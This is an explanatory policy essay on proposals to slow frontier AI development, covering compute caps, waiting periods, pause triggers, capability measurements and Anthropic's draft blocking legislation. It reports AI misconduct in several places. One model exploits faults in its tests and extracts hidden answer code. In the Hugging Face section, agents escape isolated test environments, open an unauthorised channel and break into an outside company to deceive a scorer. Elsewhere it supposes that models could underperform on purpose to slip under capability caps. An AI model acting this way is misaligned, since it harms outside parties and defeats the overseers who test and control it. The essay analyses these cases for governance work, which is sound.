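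A cap on the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research also weakens over time, because companies keep buying chips. If a company cut that share from 66% to 15% and its total compute then doubled every year, capabilities research would have as much compute as before the cut in just over two years.

Leicht observes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. For example, a company could sell access to its model to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

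Limits on research may also set the United States back less than they seem to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States would lose only the smaller advantage under a rule that slows research but lets companies keep building data centres.

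### Limiting the overall rate

A government could instead limit the result and let companies choose their methods, for example by capping how fast models' scores rise on a combined measure of capability. Companies would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November. According to Lotz, they want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and those limits would change over time.

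In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself. A risk ceiling rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design, whereas a compute limit rewards it only for going slower. But the ceiling in the group's own example would still allow a large risk. The example supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a ceiling could cut this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Under that ceiling, each of three frontier companies could impose a risk of roughly 1% a month. For comparison, the group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

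Such a ceiling also depends on assessors' judgements, which companies would press them to soften, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is cruder, but it applies equally to every frontier company.

### How Anthropic's answer moved

In June, Favaro and Clark asked for an option to slow or pause frontier development but did not define frontier development. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, eventually signed by at least 1,386 employees, narrowed the subject to "automated AI development" but did not specify which part of it to restrict. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary written the next day, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The broad request made that agreement easier, because companies that would disagree about a cap on training or research could all support having options.

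Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for going further: AI's growing part in building its successors, and an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
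3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He considers current models worth studying and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

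The September essay did not settle which activity would slow down. In November, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing but argued for slowing down "enough to navigate it safely", and outlined a US law with five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of them at length:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
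- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A waiting period would prevent fully autonomous self-improvement.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds before safety and security catch up, in the words that ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes.

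The last principle narrows the gap between the June and November proposals. If a government blocks a training run until safety improves, the company has to pause, even if Amodei doesn't call it that. He rejects a general halt but accepts halts for particular models. He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, which goes beyond the power over deployment that Anthropic requested in June. But Favaro and Clark's June proposal would have stopped all the leading laboratories under the same conditions, whereas this rule could stop one company while its better-prepared rivals continued.

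Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but doubts that it is the best way to slow AI now. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough. He prefers caps on research compute, which don't require such judgements.

### What the waiting periods cover

Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from AI models writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years, to full recursive self-improvement. The waiting period is his attempt to draw a line between the two.

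Under the proposed law, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. In its own trial, Anthropic has committed to a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

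As worded, neither rule stops the company from selling the new model, studying its safety or using it for ordinary office work. The company can also keep using older models for capabilities research and to train the next model. It could dispute which uses of the new model are restricted. For instance, if the new model repairs a fault in the training software, it has arguably helped to improve its successor.

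annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a stricter design that avoids part of this argument. A company could use a new model internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The clock would start when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model, so the company could not test one version and then use another. Training could continue in the meantime. The post rejects a ban on further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would pile up while training waited.

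Such a wait slows progress. Suppose, for example, that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that each would take twelve months of research at the original speed. Once the first model exists, the second takes six months, the third three and the fourth one and a half. With a two-month wait, researchers spend the first two months of each round working with the previous model at half the speed, so each of these rounds takes one month longer.

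| Model | Months of research without a wait | With a two-month wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 | 67% |

The wait therefore has its greatest effect when progress is fastest. According to the AI Futures Project, a cap on research compute instead delays progress most while models are still relatively weak. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, so that the cap slows research immediately and the wait takes effect as models improve. They wrote partly in reply to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal use to moving compute.

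A wait would also postpone the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. If the wait applied only inside companies, the public would probably get new models before AI researchers could use them, which would give society more warning than it has now.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on research requires audited compute records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

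### What Anthropic delayed in November

News reports on 30 November described Anthropic's announcement differently because it contained several measures. The January date in Constantin's headline refers to the start of pre-training, not a product launch. Anthropic postponed the start from November by at least six weeks to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

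Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Constantin writes that this pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the systems that check for harmful uses, and that it had already delayed some launches. The company also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. These moves reduce the labour available for capabilities research, so they are also an input limit.

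Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company that starts a training run late can fall behind its competitors while still continuing its research. The run then begins with better methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress makes the same compute about 14% more effective.

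| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same | About 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

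In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock reach similar figures for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the waiting periods assume that the companies comply throughout.

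Only the research cap comes close to Amodei's standard of an extra year or two. Häggström first compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the lower speed to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

The critics also disagree with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

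## Setting the trigger for a pause

Telling whether society and alignment research are keeping up with AI requires measuring how fast AI is advancing, how well people are coping, or both. The June essay sets no threshold for either. Possible measures of AI progress include the length of the tasks that models can complete and the share of AI research they do. Possible measures of how well people are coping include safety test results, serious incidents and the time institutions take to respond.

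### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are tidier than most real work and the fair comparison is with a new recruit who doesn't know the project.

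Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks that AI models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The doubling time depends on where the series starts. In January, METR (2026) calculated about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole series.

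The trend had not slowed by the end of the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gave METR's latest results, from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

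Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take almost 15 months. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The old task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks should help measure the most capable models, but METR says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

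A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for a trigger, since a model that fails half the time is poorly suited to running a laboratory unattended. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

Cheating on tests adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so METR could have put it above or below a threshold by changing the scoring rule.

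### The share of AI research that AI does

A model's ability to handle long tasks may not reflect how much it speeds up AI research, so the June essay also gives figures from inside the company.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, not their importance |
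| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
| Output that 130 research staff thought they gained from Mythos Preview | 4 times, at the median, in March 2026 | Anthropic expects that the true figure was lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another Claude model judged success |
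| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | From about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the original code was |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 64% of 129 moments in April 2026, from 51% in November 2025 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong |

The training-code test is the cleanest of these because the goal and the scoring stayed the same for every model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. But the test covers only work with a clear target, and Anthropic warns against treating its results as speed-ups of real training.

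Making one part of research faster has a limited effect on the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a fraction p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. With p at 40% and s at 8, research becomes only about 1.5 times faster, and even instant coding would make it no more than 1.7 times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more code.

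The last row of the table is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people still mostly do. Anthropic showed Claude the start of a real session in which a researcher later took a detour, and asked it for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared that step with the researcher's. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% in the table and this 20% held generally, more than 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be of the weaker kind for Claude to do better more than half the time. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the 64% is evidence of improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

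Claude has also run a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

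METR, an outside evaluator, checked the overall effect in the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, including about fifteen interviews. METR tracked how fast the scores of Anthropic's models were rising on a combined index of benchmarks, rather than counting code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

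These figures confirm that research has sped up, but by much less than the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold gain that staff reported. The wording of a threshold also matters a lot. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier speed, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A trigger set at a doubling from any cause would be close to firing, while one set at a doubling from AI alone would still be some way off.

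A dispute of this kind has already happened. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

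Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but any trigger based on internal data therefore needs an adjudicator who is allowed to see the data.

### Safety tests and the capacity to respond

Safety tests are closer to the purpose of a pause, since a model that improves quickly but behaves well is less worrying than one that improves slowly and behaves badly. But their results depend heavily on the test conditions. After the summer's security incident, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported a new test of how readily a model breaks into the computer systems around it. The tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that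 ordinary ChatGPT users get. A company could therefore pass by testing the customer version while its researchers used a version without those protections. To prevent this, a trigger would have to specify the test conditions in advance and cover models used inside the company.

Institutions' capacity to respond is the hardest of the five to measure, but backlogs are one place to start. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. The number of known but unfixed flaws would show whether defenders were falling behind.

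Evaluators have a backlog too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and in the spring its page listed three recent models without a measurement, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A mechanism could treat a growing number of untested frontier models as a warning in itself. There is no comparable indicator for legislatures or labour markets, so anyone who wants a pause to let them catch up will probably have to rely on judgement.

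### How early the alarm must sound

After an alarm, governments and companies would need time to confirm the measurement, agree that the conditions apply, send inspectors and wind down training runs. If capability doubles every d months and the pause takes L months to take effect, the trigger must be no higher than 2^(−L/d) times the level to be avoided. For example, if d is four and L is twelve, capability doubles three times before the pause takes effect, so the trigger must be no higher than one eighth of that level.

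| Time the mechanism takes to start | Trigger level, doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 months | 56% | 59% | 73% |
| 6 months | 31% | 35% | 53% |
| 12 months | 10% | 12.5% | 28% |
| 24 months | 1% | 1.6% | 8% |

Suppose governments want a pause to take effect before models can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months and the pause takes twelve months to set up, governments would need to begin by the time models reach 20 hours. METR's measurements passed that point during 2026. Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more in May, and the best models were at about 40 hours by November. If governments had begun the setup in November, the pause would have taken effect when models were at about 320 hours, or eight working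 weeks.

The measurements are noisy enough to affect whether a trigger fires. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66 hours. A 20-hour trigger would have fired if it used the upper limit, but not if it used the best estimate.

The calculation also assumes a steady doubling time. If AI speeds up its own development just after the alarm, and the doubling time falls to two months, capability doubles six times in a year. The trigger would then have to be set at one sixty-fourth of the capability level that the pause is meant to prevent. A threshold that low would stop work on models that most people regard as harmless, and few governments would accept it.

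Reducing the time needed to start a pause is better than lowering the threshold. If the agreement, inspectors and monitoring were already in place and companies could stop within a month, they could safely continue until they reached 84% of the level to be avoided. A mechanism could therefore have an early trigger that starts the preparations and a later one that stops the work. A false alarm at the early trigger would waste some money and diplomats' time.

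### Automatic thresholds, expert judgement and incidents

An automatic threshold stops work when a test score passes a set level, with no further decision. Its great advantage is that nobody needs the courage to order a pause. But the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If three companies each test four new models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a crossing, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Requiring a second, independent test to agree cuts this to about 3%. But if each test detects a real crossing 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

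Fixed tests also stop measuring progress once every model scores close to full marks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real bugs, scores rose from a few per cent to nearly the maximum in two years.

Companies could also game a threshold. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post about the older task set, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. The post discussed the concern that developers might train on similar tasks to make their models look better. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could instead make its model fail a few tasks, or keep its strongest model away from the evaluators.

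Experts can consider evidence that no formula includes, and they would not treat 1.97 as very different from two. But they can be slow to believe a change. On 14 January the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March she already thought her forecasts were much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026), and by November the best models were at about her 80th percentile. Cotra works at METR and knows the measurements well, so a panel of less specialised people would probably have done worse.

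Experts can also raise the alarm too early. Amodei thinks the signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause did so. A company can influence a panel without bribing it, because the company controls most of what the panel sees.

An incident-based trigger fires after something has gone wrong, which makes it easier to defend in public than one based on a score. But it is hard to decide how serious the incident must be. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated their users' or developers' intentions. Pausing for every such case would stop the industry almost continuously, so the threshold must be higher than that, but still low enough to trigger a pause before a catastrophe.

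Incident triggers also reward companies for weak monitoring, because the company with the best monitoring will report the most incidents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. A trigger would work only if that logging were compulsory and failure to monitor counted as a violation.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in computer environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents escaped, communicated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the AI safety organisations METR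 and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the channel and 700 that took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

OpenAI's account shows that its staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one weakness and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. By 8 July the agents had restored their channel, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer who might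 have been affected. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

| Possible trigger | When it would have fired | Time from the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test gains forbidden internet access | Late May, when a team noticed it | About six weeks before |
| An outside test finds a record rate of cheating | 26 June, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 days before |
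| Agents seriously breach the company's own systems | 5 July, if the security team had understood the cause | 6 days before |
| Automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning | On OpenAI's later analysis, had its new monitoring been running | More than a day before |
| Confirmed harm to another company | 20 July | 9 days after |
| A threshold for task length or research speed | Probably never | – |

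The cheating result was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played only a smaller part in the attack, though OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale. A trigger based on that result would have been right partly by luck. The task-length threshold fails because METR publishes measurements of public models, and the main model in the attack was not public.

The trigger that gives the longest warning would also fire most often, given how many similar incidents METR has recorded. It could still work for a single company if the required response were small, such as stopping one set of tests until somebody had investigated. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, under which staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An international mechanism could also make pausing the default, but mistakenly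 stopping the industry would do far more damage than mistakenly stopping a test.

The incident caused a slowdown even without an agreed trigger. OpenAI isolated the model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Competitors had no duty to do the same. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. If he was right, a mechanism that took a year to start could come too late even if work on it began in September.

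### Doubts about recursive self-improvement

Some critics think no trigger is needed. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a group that studies internet policy, responded to the June essay by citing its own research, which disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It noted that three years had passed since the 2023 letter without disaster, and that unemployment was still low, at 4.3%. IGP also argues that the main obstacle to a pause is that rival states would refuse to commit to one, not the problem of how to verify it.

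The unemployment rate is weak evidence on this point, since AI could speed up AI research long before it put many people out of work. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the first part of the essay's argument hard to dismiss. But faster research does not have to lead to a system that people can't control, and METR's figures don't show that it will.

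Others questioned Anthropic's motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who saw some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay.

Favaro and Clark include a scenario in which progress stalls because exponential curves turn out to be S-curves that flatten. More data and compute might not produce the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, in which case developers would need a new idea. Chips, electricity or the connections between machines might run short, or a sudden shock might cut the supply. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability they can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same curve, which has not yet bent. But as METR notes, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the absence of a bend so far is little evidence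 of when one will come.

The autumn's evidence on judgement favours the sceptics more than the evidence on speed does. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

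Favaro and Clark had already answered this objection. They argue that most AI progress comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models already do this well. Even if people keep choosing the direction, they argue, each person can steer far more work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

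A good trigger would not require the two sides to agree. If models never learn to choose worthwhile research questions, a threshold based on that skill will never be met, so sceptics would lose nothing by accepting it. But a task-length threshold set a year ahead of the danger would stop work even if progress was about to stall. That is a reason to use task length to start preparations, and to make the pause itself depend on evidence that models can direct research without people.

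## Giving governments the power to block dangerous systems

A company that had agreed to pause could refuse when the pause was triggered, and its government would then need the legal authority to make it stop. In its policy package of 10 June, Anthropic asked for governments to have such a blocking power.

### How the June framework would work

Anthropic (2026) set out the procedure in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which places duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, assuming that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour and training uses 40% of its capacity. Many start-ups could afford that, but few would also meet the revenue or spending test. The rules would therefore not cover a small company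 that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. It includes automated research only to the extent that it could make the other three worse.

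The company tests its own models first. It publishes a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with each significant release, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Starting six months after the law takes effect, it must also use an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator reads the unredacted reports, examines the company's most capable models and publishes a review that includes any disagreement about the level of risk. Because companies might choose lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

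An agency, which Anthropic does not name, would then check for four violations:

1. The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

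For any of these, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the fault. In extreme cases, it could also seek limits on models already in use. Quartz (2026) called this a power to "block or delay" deployments, though a ban that ends when the company fixes the problem is in practice a delay. Separate civil penalties for failures such as skipping an evaluation would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, but Anthropic doesn't suggest a percentage.

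In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He writes that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but the framework doesn't require approval before a model is released. The system card comes out when the model does, and the next risk report may follow months later. An agency that relied on these documents might not learn that a model was dangerous until customers already had it.

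Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The framework offers several safeguards that legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue for a remedy rather than impose one, and it might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly to a court. In an emergency, the agency might issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

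### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

None of the remedies would let an agency stop a training run. It is less clear whether an agency could stop a company from using a model internally. The agency could find out about a dangerous internal model, because Anthropic defines catastrophic risk to include a model's development, storage and use, and the framework's risk reports would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the public ones. But the agency could forbid only "deployment". Elsewhere the framework refers to models that a company "deploys internally", so the agency could argue that a ban on deployment covers them. The company would reply that legislators meant public release, and a court would have to decide, perhaps while the model was still in use.

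The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition of "deployment" could matter. The attack came from models under test, and testing is even harder to call "deployment" than internal research is. Under the framework, companies would report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the break-in. But OpenAI might not have had to report the attack at all. The definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights or malicious tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Only the last looks close to what happened, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

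A government with only this power could not enforce the pause that Favaro and Clark describe, because companies could keep training models they did not release. If legislators also limited the agency to acting on the four violations, it could not order a stop on the grounds that AI had crossed an internationally agreed threshold. A company that had published every report on time and whose public models were safe would have committed none of those violations.

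Two amendments would close most of this gap. The first would add a fifth ground for action, a ruling by the agreement's adjudicator that the trigger has occurred. The second would extend the remedies to training and internal use. Amodei moved towards the second in November, when he proposed blocking the training of models whose capabilities have advanced faster than their safety. In June he had written that tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but that policy should not get ahead of the dangers then emerging.

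### The draft bill of October

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. However, the bill's blocking power is much narrower than the one in the framework.

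To justify a block, a risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The remaining risk in the June framework, automated research, is not a ground for blocking, but the draft addresses it in other provisions.

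An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case there, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

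TechSpot reports that the draft also bars every other federal department, agency or office from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This wording suggests that a court order might cover all three, but press accounts describe the order as blocking release or use.

### One model under both texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model, X, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses X internally for two months and then starts selling it.

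| What happens | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses X to design its next model | The agency can act only if "deployment" includes internal use and it finds a violation | Commerce has no ground for a block unless X threatens an imminent catastrophe of a listed kind |
| X goes on sale after an evaluator has had only two days with it | Too little time is a violation, so the agency can seek a ban on further releases until a proper evaluation takes place | A poor evaluation is not a ground for a block |
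| The evaluator later finds that a biology graduate could use X to make a dangerous virus, but knows of nobody who is trying | Significant risk is a violation, so the agency can seek a fine, hold back the next model and perhaps restrict X | Commerce must persuade a judge that the risk is imminent, and the company can answer that nobody is planning an attack |
| Police find a group equipping a laboratory with X's help | The agency can seek to restrict X, perhaps with an emergency order | A judge can block X if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |

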